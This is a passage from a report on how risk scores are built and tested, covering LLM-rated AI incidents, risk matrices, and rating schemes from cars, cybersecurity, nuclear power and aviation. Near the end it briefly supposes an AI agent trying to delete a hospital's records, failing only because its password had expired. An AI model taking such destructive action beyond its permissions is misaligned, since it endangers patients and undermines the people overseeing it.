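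To fix this, MIT asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations for their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on each of the tracker's five classifications. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents the clarifications were based on, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases. MIT plans to set some incidents aside for a later check.

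The comparison also favors the models because a consensus contains less random error than one person's rating. Suppose that a model and both reviewers make independent errors of the same size, with variance v. The squared difference between the two reviewers then averages 2v. If the consensus is the midpoint of their ratings, the squared difference between the model and the consensus averages only v + v/2 = 1.5v. The model therefore seems to agree with the consensus more closely than the reviewers agree with each other, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A human kappa of 0.31 is also a low standard for a model to exceed. Mylius reported that severity ratings for about 20% of the tracker's incidents differed from a human's, but some of those differences may have been due to human error.

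MIT also ran each model three times on each incident. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%, even though Haiku was among the best at rating severity. Consistency is useful for tracking trends, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, since a model that rated everything 3 would be perfectly consistent.

Agreement was much higher when raters answered a narrower question. For the EuroSafeAI index, Emmerson and colleagues asked two people to grade 95 responses from AI models against the rubric of the relevant benchmark. The two raters' kappa was 0.82. Two language models that graded the same kind of response had kappas of 0.78 and 0.79 with the human raters, and 0.83 with each other across 12,039 responses. These are ordinary kappas, which count every disagreement equally, so they aren't strictly comparable with MIT's. Still, people may agree more easily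 on whether a reply helps an attacker than on how badly an incident in the news harmed civil rights. Within the index, agreement between people and one of the models fell to 0.66 for harmful manipulation, the vaguest of the four risks.

### When most ratings are 3 or 4

MIT warns that language models can show "score-range bias", meaning their ratings cluster in a narrow band of the scale. This range compression happens before any formula combines the ratings. If a model rates both a leaked email address and a leaked medical database as 3 for severity, no later calculation can separate them. The pilot doesn't report how widely each of the eight models spread its ratings, so the size of the problem in the tracker is unknown.

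People also cluster their answers on a few scores. Douglas Hubbard, a critic of common risk management methods, found that about 75% of all answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4, according to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a post on the blog Eight to Late. If that holds for likelihood and severity independently, about 56% of hazards (0.75²) fall into four of the 25 cells of a 5 by 5 matrix. In the matrix used earlier for the four chatbot hazards, those cells are Medium if severity is 3 and High if it is 4, whether likelihood is 3 or 4. The risk level of more than half the hazards would then depend only on whether the scorer chose 3 or 4 for severity.

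With three ratings, 42% of hazards (0.75³) would have only 3s and 4s. Their products can take only four of the 30 possible values (27, 36, 48 and 64). A company that moved from five levels to ten would gain little if its staff still used only the middle of the scale.

Clustered scores aren't always a mistake, because a list that leaves out trivial hazards and those already fixed may contain mostly moderate ones. To check whether the scores are wrong, a company could ask its staff to rate past incidents whose cost it already knows. If incidents that cost $10,000 and $10 million both get a 3, the raters or the definitions are at fault.

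### Words and worldviews

Many scales define their levels in words, such as "unlikely" or "probable". Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Por on how the UN's climate science panel communicates uncertainty. People understood the same terms very differently, even when they had specific guidelines on what the terms meant. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar case from intelligence work, where analysts took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. For an event that would kill 1,000 people, expected deaths would range from 200 to 800.

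Putting numbers on the levels fixes part of this, but assessors also disagree for reasons other than wording. *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examined ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard, and the ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the differences to the assessors' worldviews and beliefs, and to psychological and social factors that people seldom acknowledge.

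They therefore reject the claim that matrices are simple and transparent, which is one of the main arguments for using them. As Elmontsri (2014) explains in *Review of the strengths and weaknesses of risk matrices*, a hazard's position in the matrix depends on countless considerations, some of which the rater may not be aware of, and hardly anyone writes down the reasons. Leisure hazards are very different from AI risks, but a severity scale for AI has to compare injuries with lost privacy and damage to democracy, so values probably play at least as large a part. If two assessors disagree about how much privacy matters, averaging their ratings hides the disagreement without resolving it.

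### How people read a matrix

Sutherland and colleagues studied people who read risk matrices rather than those who assign the ratings. They ran two randomised online experiments with a sample of British adults that matched the national population in age and sex, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw one or two fictional flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

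The likelihood bands came from the UK's National Risk Register, in which each band is about five times as high as the one below. This is easy to overlook when the bands are labeled 1 to 5. Going from band 4 (5–25%) to band 3 (1–5%) is one step on the matrix, as is going from band 3 to band 2 (0.2–1%), but the first lowers the midpoint by 12 percentage points and the second by only 2.4.

The first experiment had 1,426 participants and compared three matrices with a short text. People who used the standard matrix got an average of 7.60 of the 18 comparisons right, and those who read the text got 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only people who used a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did significantly better than those who read the text, with an average of 7.75. All groups did well on easier questions, such as how likely risk A was.

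In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, half saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the previous one. They also varied whether the meaning of the levels appeared in a separate key or directly on the axes (or in the sentences of the text). These are the average scores out of 18:

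| Labels | Meaning of the levels | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the largest difference. Using the labels 1 to 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, while people who used the standard matrix scored only about half a point higher overall than people who read the text. People who read the text with the labels 1 to 625 and a separate key did much better than people who used the standard matrix with the labels 1 to 5.

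Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk is than another, which people can read directly off the new labels. But the gain was only somewhat smaller when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. The new labels slightly lowered scores on the easiest questions, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar.

People still made many errors with better labels. Even the best of the 12 groups got seven of the 18 comparisons wrong on average. The labels are also accurate only if each level is five times the one below it. A developer that labels its severity levels 1 to 625 claims that the top level is 625 times as bad as the bottom one, and would have to justify that. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers can make a rough assessment look precise.

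The experiments have other limits. Most participants were new to matrices, and the results may differ for people who use them at work. Each matrix showed at most two risks, and the advantage of a table over text might be larger with 20 risks. Sutherland and colleagues left the effect of colour for later work, although many matrices rely on it. Participants did not rate any hazards, so the experiments measure only the errors people make when reading a matrix, which add to any errors the raters made.

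### What dashboard users think they understand

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the EuroSafeAI dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table gives the number who answered 4 or 5 to some of them:

| What the user reported | Users out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Understands what the score represents | 20 |
| Knows whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| Can tell whether the dashboard shows the average or the worst case | 17 |
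| Understands how that choice can change the reading of a company's rank | 14 |
| Can tell a missing measurement from a poor result | 12 |
| Finds it clear that one total can't establish that a company is safe | 12 |
| Understands what the score does not represent | 10 |

Eleven people did not report understanding what the score leaves out, and only one person was unsure what it represents. So at least ten of the 21 thought they knew what the score meant but were not confident about its limits, and they are the readers most likely to treat a B+ as proof of safety.

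The survey was small, and the researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach. It measured what people believed they understood but did not test them. Sutherland and colleagues did test their participants, many of whom would presumably also have said that they understood the matrix. Across all 13 statements in the survey, 71% of the answers were a 4 or a 5, which may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with positive statements. The differences between statements are therefore more informative than the totals.

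EuroSafeAI's dashboard is unusually open because users can look up the tests behind every score. Fifteen of the 21 survey respondents said it encouraged them to check how other settings would change the ranking. People who see only a letter grade in a news headline can do neither, so they probably know even less about the grade's limits, but the survey had no such group for comparison.

### The practical case for scores

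People who defend matrices and scores mostly accept the criticisms but argue that organisations still need these tools. Fine's reason still applies, since a company that can't fix every hazard at once has to choose which to fix first. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first. Elmontsri, who had worked with the matrix used by England's National Health Service, values it because staff without special training can grade a risk on a standard form, and because the form makes it harder for a department with a hidden agenda to inflate or play down a risk.

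In 2023, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended risk matrices to companies building advanced AI. They say a matrix helps a company explain its risks to its leadership and auditors, and compare catastrophic risks with financial or legal ones. For AI, they suggest adding a "global" severity level above "catastrophic", giving severity more weight than likelihood, and, where nobody can estimate the likelihood, rating how vulnerable the company's safeguards are instead. They also warn that two risks of the lowest priority don't add up to one of the next priority. They base their recommendation on standards and other industries' practice, not on experiments that measured whether matrices improve decisions.

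The consultant Julian Talbot gives the most detailed defence of risk matrices in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017). He argues that most of their flaws matter only when people use a matrix in isolation. In his view, a manager will deal with any risk in the top ten, so it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. The matrix should start a discussion, and the manager should make the decision after also considering the cost and benefit of each measure. This answers Cox's objection that a matrix can't allocate a budget, as long as managers do consider those costs and benefits.

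Talbot also writes that independent teams will probably produce similar or even identical rankings if an organisation defines its risks and scales well, a claim researchers can test. A good definition of a risk names the consequence, the asset at risk, the source of the threat and the event. "Compromise of sensitive information", for example, is too vague to rate because it covers both espionage and an employee posting the wrong file.

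The evidence supports a weaker version of Talbot's claim. EuroSafeAI's raters agreed closely when they had a rubric and a single response to grade, and clearer instructions helped MIT's models. But MIT's reviewers had written definitions and their agreement on severity was still only 0.31, and Ball and Watt's assessors still disagreed widely after long reflection. Neither result directly refutes Talbot, whose claim is about rankings. If one team rates four hazards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, no rating matches but the order is identical. MIT could test the claim by publishing how similarly its two reviewers ranked the ten incidents.

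Talbot is also wrong that adding the two ratings or multiplying them gives the same result for setting priorities. A hazard rated 1 and 5 ranks above one rated 2 and 3 when the ratings are added (6 to 5), but below it when they are multiplied (5 to 6). He is also wrong that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards. Analysts can compare nearly all pairs by expected harm in real units when the rates are known, although for many AI hazards they aren't.

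In a later post, Talbot (2023) complains that critics choose badly designed matrices for their analysis. Sutherland and colleagues' results partly support him, because changing the labels improved performance considerably. But badly designed matrices are common. All 30 of the oil and gas papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed broke at least one of Cox's rules.

MIT's pilot gives some support to the claim that scores structure discussion. The reviewers could see from their separate ratings exactly where they disagreed, and they then settled every case. A team can get this benefit from the individual ratings without calculating a total. The claim that scores reach non-specialists holds for simple messages. Nearly all of EuroSafeAI's users knew which direction was better, but far fewer felt sure of the limits, and most of the British participants struggled to compare risks on a standard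 matrix.

None of these studies compared the decisions of teams that used a score with those of teams that didn't. User satisfaction is poor evidence that a scoring method works, because people can be convinced that an ineffective method works. Hubbard likens this to a placebo effect. He regards most scoring methods as "borderline or worthless" and thinks they may lead to worse decisions than unaided judgment.

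Yet Hubbard himself cites the best evidence in favour of scores. Research by Dawes found that simple weighted sums produced better clinical judgments than clinicians' intuition, even when the weights came from intuition. People are good at identifying which factors matter but bad at combining them, and a formula combines them the same way every time. The researchers established this by checking the scores against what later happened to patients. An AI developer could do the same for frequent harms such as wrong medical advice, by recording its scores in advance and counting the injuries, but it has no outcomes to check against for catastrophes that have never happened.

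## Industries that combined risk factors and revised the method

Carmakers, software security teams, nuclear regulators and aviation authorities combine risk factors into ratings, and they have years of failures, attacks or accidents to learn from. Some changed their method after criticism and others kept it. Arithmetic can show whether a new method sorts hazards more sensibly than the old one, but there is very little evidence about whether the new method led to better decisions.

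### How Action Priority sorts car faults

Engineers in the car industry traditionally prioritised faults by the risk priority number, the product of severity, occurrence and detection, despite its gaps and ties. The American Automotive Industry Action Group's manual (AIAG, 2008) already suggested that they should not use it as their main measure of risk. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with a rating called Action Priority. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), they also produced a joint handbook because suppliers to both American and European carmakers had been working with two sets of rating tables.

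Action Priority still uses three ratings from 1 to 10, but engineers look up the result in a table instead of multiplying. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condenses the table into a single matrix. This is the part for the most severe failures, those rated 9 or 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 (almost certain) | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 (unlikely) |
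|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If the result is High, the team must improve the design or the checks, or write down why the existing ones are good enough. It should do the same for Medium. Low requires no action.

Here are three invented faults with the same risk priority number. The ratings for the brake hose and the trim come from Barsalou:

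| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hose bursts, but inspection finds most bad hoses | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| Trim is slightly discoloured, and nobody checks it | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| Steering joint breaks, but very rarely | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |

Action Priority ranks the brake hose and the trim differently, which the risk priority number could not do. It also limits how much a good rating on one factor can offset a bad rating on another. If nobody inspected the hoses, their detection rating would be 10 and their risk priority number 600. Good inspection alone would cut this number to 120, but the Action Priority would stay High until the hoses also burst less often.

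A more severe fault doesn't always rank higher. The steering joint gets a Low, while a fault with a severity of 5, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 6 gets a High. This is an advantage over Wheeler's three-digit codes, which always put a more severe fault first, however rare it is. But a small change in one rating can alter the result. If the steering joint's detection rating rises from 4 to 5, the result becomes Medium, and at 7 it becomes High.

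The table also still compresses the range, because about a third of the 1,000 possible combinations are High and it doesn't rank them. Wheeler's safety hazard and his fault in fit and finish, which tied at 360, would both be High if their ratings stayed the same under the new handbook's scales. A team with 50 High faults needs another way to decide where to start.

The brake hose example also overstates the improvement over the old method. Quality Digest (2020) notes that the previous approach already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. Action Priority mainly helps companies that ignored this rule. It also relaxes the rule, since the steering joint now needs no action.

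Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. Acting on every fault with a risk priority number of 100 or more would require 5,141 actions, while acting only on faults rated High would require 3,199. Acting on both High and Medium faults would require about as many actions as the old threshold, though not always for the same faults. The simulation included 249 High faults with a risk priority number below 100 and 625 Low faults with a number of 100 or more.

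The simulation shows how the methods sort ratings, but it can't show that cars became safer. It made every rating from 1 to 10 equally common, which is unlikely in a real factory, and it included no data on failures. *Improvement of the Risk Assessment System Based on the FMEA Action Priority* (Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues, 2024) proposes two alternatives to the Action Priority table, with the same number of categories for each rating. SAE International (2021) added Action Priority to its own standard, which according to Barsalou still lets engineers use the risk priority number instead.

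### Why a fatal hazard can get a low integrity level

ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, kept its combined rating. Engineers rate the possible results of a system malfunction on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from 1 to 3, where 3 includes death. Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often a driver is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how many cars have the system. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other people in traffic could avoid the harm.

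As Krisper explains, engineers add the three ratings and convert the total into an automotive safety integrity level. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

| Harm if the system malfunctions | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, in everyday driving | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
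| Death, in a very rare situation | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | A |
| Minor injury, in everyday driving | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Death, in everyday driving, but easy to prevent | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |

Low exposure reduces a fatal hazard from D to A, one level below a minor injury in everyday driving. There is a good argument for this, although it looks like harmful compensation. The scales are roughly logarithmic, so adding the ratings is like multiplying the quantities they represent. If each step means a factor of ten, the death is 100 times as bad as the injury, but the dangerous situation is 1,000 times as rare. The expected harm from the fatal malfunction is then a tenth of that from the minor one, which corresponds to one level.

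The ratings also leave out how often the system malfunctions. The integrity level determines how much work engineers must do to prevent malfunctions, so they can't use a low failure rate to justify doing less. A malfunction that is dangerous only in rare situations can happen more often than one that is always dangerous and still cause the same expected harm.

The argument depends on the factor of ten, which ratings based on words such as "a few times a year" support only loosely. It also depends on the top of the severity scale, where a malfunction that kills one person and one that kills five both get a 3. This matters little for cars, which carry few people, but a developer that copied the scale for AI would give the same severity to one death and a million. A low exposure rating could then reduce the level of a catastrophe as easily as that of a single accident.

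Krisper notes that requirements grow so steeply with the level that a single component may be unable to meet them, in which case engineers divide the task among independent components with lower levels. If one cause can disable all the components, they aren't independent and the lower levels are unjustified. The benefits of the levels are hard to measure because carmakers changed many other things about their cars while adopting the standard, so a fall in accidents wouldn't show that the levels caused it.

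### What was wrong with the CVSS formula

Critics of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 rating that OWASP's score for AI agents builds on, have objected to both its formula and how people use its scores.

Mell, Spring and colleagues, in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, examined version 3 because parts of its formula were "non-intuitive and unjustified by the CVSS specification". For a flaw that lets an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable software, for example, the impact is:

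impact = 7.52 × (x − 0.029) − 3.25 × (x − 0.02)^15

Here x combines the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is whether attackers can read data, change it or make the system unusable. Total loss of one gives an impact of 4.0, of two 5.8, and of all three 6.0. The third loss adds only 0.2 or 0.3 points, depending on rounding, and the formula contains no explanation for why it should matter so much less than the second.

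Mell and colleagues found that CVSS scores closely, though not perfectly, matched the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. This supports the scores but not the reasoning behind the formula, and it doesn't show that fixing flaws in order of their scores prevents the most harm.

More seriously, many users treated severity as risk. The base score describes how easy a flaw is to exploit and what an attacker would gain, but not how likely an attack is or how important the affected system is. CVSS had optional ratings for both, but Rapid7 (2023), a security company, says that only the base ratings had been in practical use, mainly because the others take time and resources. Users could therefore fix a flaw that scores 9.8 but has never been attacked before they fix one that scores 7 and that criminals are using every day.

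### How version 4 uses comparisons

Version 4, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a method based on expert comparisons. Its designers grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, each containing combinations of similar severity. Experts then compared combinations representing different sets and judged which was worse. The designers used these judgments to rank the 270 sets by severity, and experts chose where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin. The designers then spread the sets over the available scores and made small adjustments for differences within each set.

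Experts judge whole flaws, so nobody has to decide whether one step in "privileges required" equals one step in "attack complexity", as a product or an average would require. But the final number is still ordinal, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4.

With a single number, many different combinations of ratings must still share a score. The eleven base ratings, listed by the security company Sophos, have 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3^6 = 104,976 possible combinations, while a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 has only 101 scores. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has published a version of the method that leaves out the number and uses tables to convert the ratings directly to Low, Medium, High or Critical.

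CVSS version 4 labels each score with the types of ratings used to calculate it, to discourage people from treating severity as risk. CVSS-B uses only the base ratings, while CVSS-BTE also includes threats and the user's own environment. The label makes an incomplete score easier to recognise, but a company still has to collect the missing information. The expert comparisons are evidence that the scores reflect expert opinion about severity, but not that companies using version 4 suffer fewer attacks.

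### Forecasting attacks with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, which the base score does not measure. Its statistical model uses information about each flaw and about past attacks. FIRST, the association of security teams that also maintains CVSS, publishes EPSS.

Anyone with data on attacks can check this probability because it has a real unit. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a probability of 5% each, attackers should exploit about 50 of them within 30 days. If they exploit 200, the estimates are too low by a factor of four. No one can check a CVSS score of 7 or an Action Priority of High this way, because neither predicts how often anything will happen.

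EPSS estimates the chance of an attack somewhere in the world, not on a particular company, and it doesn't measure how bad the attack would be. Multiplying its probability by the CVSS score would again treat an ordinal rating as a numerical quantity. Keeping the two numbers separate avoids this, but the company still has to decide what to do.

### A decision tree that ends in a deadline

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces that decision directly. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to an action. CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a version with five questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much control an attacker would gain, whether attackers can automate the attack, how important the system is to the organisation's mission, and how an attack might affect public well-being.

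The four possible results were Track, Track*, Attend and Act. According to SecurityWeek, Track means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and Act means involving the organisation's leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

In June 2026, CISA went further and ordered federal agencies to use a similar table with fixed deadlines. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, describes the order as a move away from CVSS scores. CISA (2026) says that it speeds up repairs of high-risk flaws while letting agencies defer those that pose less risk. The table has four questions with two possible answers each. These are all 16 results, from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

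| Can attackers automate it, and how much control do they gain? | Not on CISA's list of exploited flaws, not publicly exposed | Not on the list, exposed | On the list, not exposed | On the list, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, partial control | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No, total control | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and an investigation |
| Yes, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
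| Yes, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and an investigation | 3 days and an investigation |

The investigation is to find out whether an attacker has already broken in.

A case from October 2026 shows how the table works. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, reported on flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. They could let hackers take control of a government web server without a password. An analyst would go through the questions like this:

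1. Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws? The answer is yes, since attackers were already using it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.
2. Can untrusted people reach the server over a public network? For a public website, they can.
3. Can attackers reliably automate the attack? Suppose the analyst doesn't know.
4. Does the attacker gain total control of the software? Suppose the answer is yes, since the flaws could give hackers control of the server.

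The result is three days and an investigation whether or not attackers can automate the attack, so the analyst doesn't need to answer that question. But if the same software ran on a server that outsiders couldn't reach, the agency would have three days for an attack that could be automated and 14 days for one that couldn't.

The table also shows how a safeguard changes the deadline. According to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, a provider can make a flaw less urgent by ensuring that attackers can't automate its exploitation or can't reach it from the internet. The analyst then changes one answer, and anyone can check whether the new answer is true.

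The table is closer to a score than it seems, because counting the yes answers, with total control as a yes, would give almost the same deadlines. Three yes answers always mean a three-day deadline, and two mean 14 days in five of the six cases. The table's main advantages over a score are that its answers are facts people can check and its result is an action. The table is also consistent, because changing an answer from no to yes never gives an agency more time.

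However, it leaves out most of what this report calls severity. CISA's 2022 version included questions about the organisation's mission and public well-being, but the 2026 table has neither. A flaw on a server that pays disability benefits therefore gets the same deadline as one on a server that advertises events, if the other answers match. The answer to the first question also depends on how quickly CISA updates its list. If attackers are using an exposed flaw that gives total control but can't be automated, the agency's deadline is 14 days while the flaw is unlisted and three days once CISA lists it.

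The new deadlines have not produced results yet. FedRAMP says agencies must start following them by 7 December 2026. Agencies could later compare how many of their systems attackers broke into, and how many repairs they made, before and after the change. A fall in both would be good evidence for the table, although attackers will also have changed their methods.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima at level 7

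Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1989 to explain events to the public. It has seven levels, and the American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* says that each is meant to be ten times as severe as the one below. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* lists three criteria: effects on people and the environment, damage to barriers that contain radiation, and failures of safety systems. An event gets the highest level it reaches on any of them, so good results on two criteria can't offset a bad one on the third.

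*International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, published by India's nuclear regulator, AERB, defines Level 7, the highest level, as a major release with widespread effects on health and the environment, and gives Chernobyl and Fukushima as the examples. But Chernobyl's release was 6.8 times as large as Fukushima's, based on figures from Japan's Ministry of the Environment of 5,200 and 770 petabecquerels, where a petabecquerel is a quadrillion radioactive decays per second.

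Two events that differ by a factor of 6.8 can easily tie, because each level covers a tenfold range. The more important fault is that level 7 has no upper limit. A release a thousand times as large as Chernobyl's would also be level 7, though it would be three levels higher if the tenfold steps continued.

After Fukushima, David Smythe, a British geophysicist, proposed a scale without a top level. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, explains that he designed the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale in the summer of 2011 because comparing the two accidents had exposed the faults of INES. Like the magnitude of an earthquake, it is a logarithm:

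magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the radioactivity released into the air outside the plant, converted to an equivalent amount of iodine-131 and measured in terabecquerels (thousandths of a petabecquerel). The factor of 20 makes the results similar in size to INES levels. With the ministry's figures, Chernobyl's magnitude is log₁₀(20 × 5,200,000) = 8.0 and Fukushima's is log₁₀(20 × 770,000) = 7.2. A release a thousand times as large as Chernobyl's would have a magnitude of 11.0.

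The new scale removes range compression at the top, but it measures the size of the release instead of the harm. Much of the radioactivity from Fukushima blew out over the Pacific, and the magnitude would have been the same if it had blown over Tokyo. The scale also can't distinguish between events that release nothing. A plant that loses several safety systems and narrowly avoids a meltdown can get an INES level high enough to alarm its regulator without releasing any radioactivity.

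INES still has seven levels. Any test of whether a tool for informing the public leads to better decisions would have to include readers, and the experiments with British adults described earlier suggest that a logarithmic scale could mislead them. Many participants had trouble with levels that each stood for five times as much as the one before. A reader who sees 8.0 and 7.2 may not realise that one release was almost seven times as large as the other. Publishing the two releases in petabecquerels would make the difference clear.

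### What accident could have followed

Actual harm is a poor guide to danger in aviation, because most dangerous events, such as two airliners missing each other by 50 metres, injure no one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the European Risk Classification Scheme, which aviation authorities in the EU have had to use since 2021 to rate such events. The rating is based on what the worst likely accident would have been and how close the event came to it.

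A letter gives the severity of that accident. X means more than 100 possible deaths, S means 20 to 100, M means 2 to 19, I means one, and E means injuries only. The letter A means that no accident was likely.

To judge how close the accident was, the assessor looks at eight barriers in a fixed order, each with a weight:

1. design and maintenance of aircraft and equipment (5)
2. planning before the flight (2)
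3. regulations and procedures (3)
4. people noticing the danger and acting on it (2)
5. warning systems (3)
6. last-moment recovery (1)
7. protections that limit the outcome, including luck (1)
8. low energy, for events such as damage on the ground (1)

The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then adds up the weights of that barrier and any later ones that remained. Earlier barriers don't count, because they had failed to stop the event. The total, from 0 to 18, becomes a digit from 0 to 9, where 0 means the accident happened and a high digit means strong barriers were left.

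Suppose that two large airliners are on course to collide. These are four ways of rating the event:

| What happened | Weights | Total | Score | Colour | Number for adding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controller noticed, and warnings and last-moment recovery remained | 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 | X3 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| A warning system stopped it, and last-moment recovery remained | 3 + 1 | 4 | X2 | Red | 10,000 |
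| The same, but the assessor also counts luck | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 | X3 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| The warning failed, and a pilot swerved at the last moment | 1 | 1 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |

The score shows severity and closeness separately. X3 and E0 both have a value of 1,000 and a yellow colour, but the codes distinguish a distant threat to more than 100 people (X3) from an accident that injured someone (E0).

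The numbers also avoid several faults of ordinary matrices. Each step in the digit changes the value by a factor of ten, so authorities can add up events without treating ten minor ones as equal to a near-disaster. The colours also match the numbers, with red scores worth at least 5,000, yellow scores 50 to 1,000, and green scores at most 10. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) criticises an older matrix from the UK's aviation regulator that multiplied ratings and gave a frequent nuisance a score of 10 but a possible serious injury a score of 9. The article recommends assessing barriers instead.

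The scheme's weak point is the choice of which barriers to count. The regulation lets assessors give a barrier they only assume was still there the same weight as one they know was there. In the example, counting luck changes a red event to yellow and cuts its value by 90%. The regulation gives no data for the weights, and adding them makes sense only if the barriers fail independently. A power cut that disabled both the warning system and the controller's screen would remove two barriers at once.

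The severity letters also compress the differences between the worst accidents. X scores only twice as high as S and ten times as high as M, and a collision that could kill 600 people gets the same X as an accident that could kill 101.

The same approach would help with AI incidents that cause no harm. If an AI agent tries to delete a hospital's records and fails only because its password has expired, a tracker that rates actual harm would record the attempt as trivial. An assessor using the aviation approach would ask what the deletion would have done to patients and whether the hospital had backups.

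The regulation contains no evidence that the scheme has made flying safer. The scheme's stated purpose is to help European authorities rate events in the same way and find the areas with the highest risk. Researchers could test whether ratings are consistent by giving the same reports to assessors in several countries. To test whether the scheme finds the highest risks, they would need to check whether the types of event with the highest totals later led to more accidents. That would take many years because accidents involving large airliners are rare.

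## Industries that set separate limits for each severity

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical sites have developed methods that set a separate maximum frequency for each severity of harm, instead of combining harms of different severity into one rating. A design has to stay within every limit.

### One limit for each class of aircraft failure

The European scheme for aviation incidents rates events after they happen, while aircraft certification sets limits beforehand. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight instruments, whatever combination of faults produces it. Each class has its own limit on the average probability per flight hour:

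| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

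Each step up in severity from minor failures lowers the limit by a factor of 100. Manufacturers don't have to calculate probabilities for minor failures, because the FAA considers ordinary industry practice good enough.

Under the FAA's method, low probabilities of minor failures can't make up for a high probability of a catastrophic one, because engineers compare each failure condition only with the limit for its own class. Suppose that a design's most likely minor, major and hazardous failures each have a tenth of the permitted probability, while a catastrophic failure is 3.5 times as likely as its limit allows. The four ratios average (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 3.5)/4 = 0.95, so a score based on the average would pass the design. It fails under the FAA's method, even though the FAA allows for uncertainty in calculations about catastrophic failures, because that allowance is normally no more than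 a factor of three.

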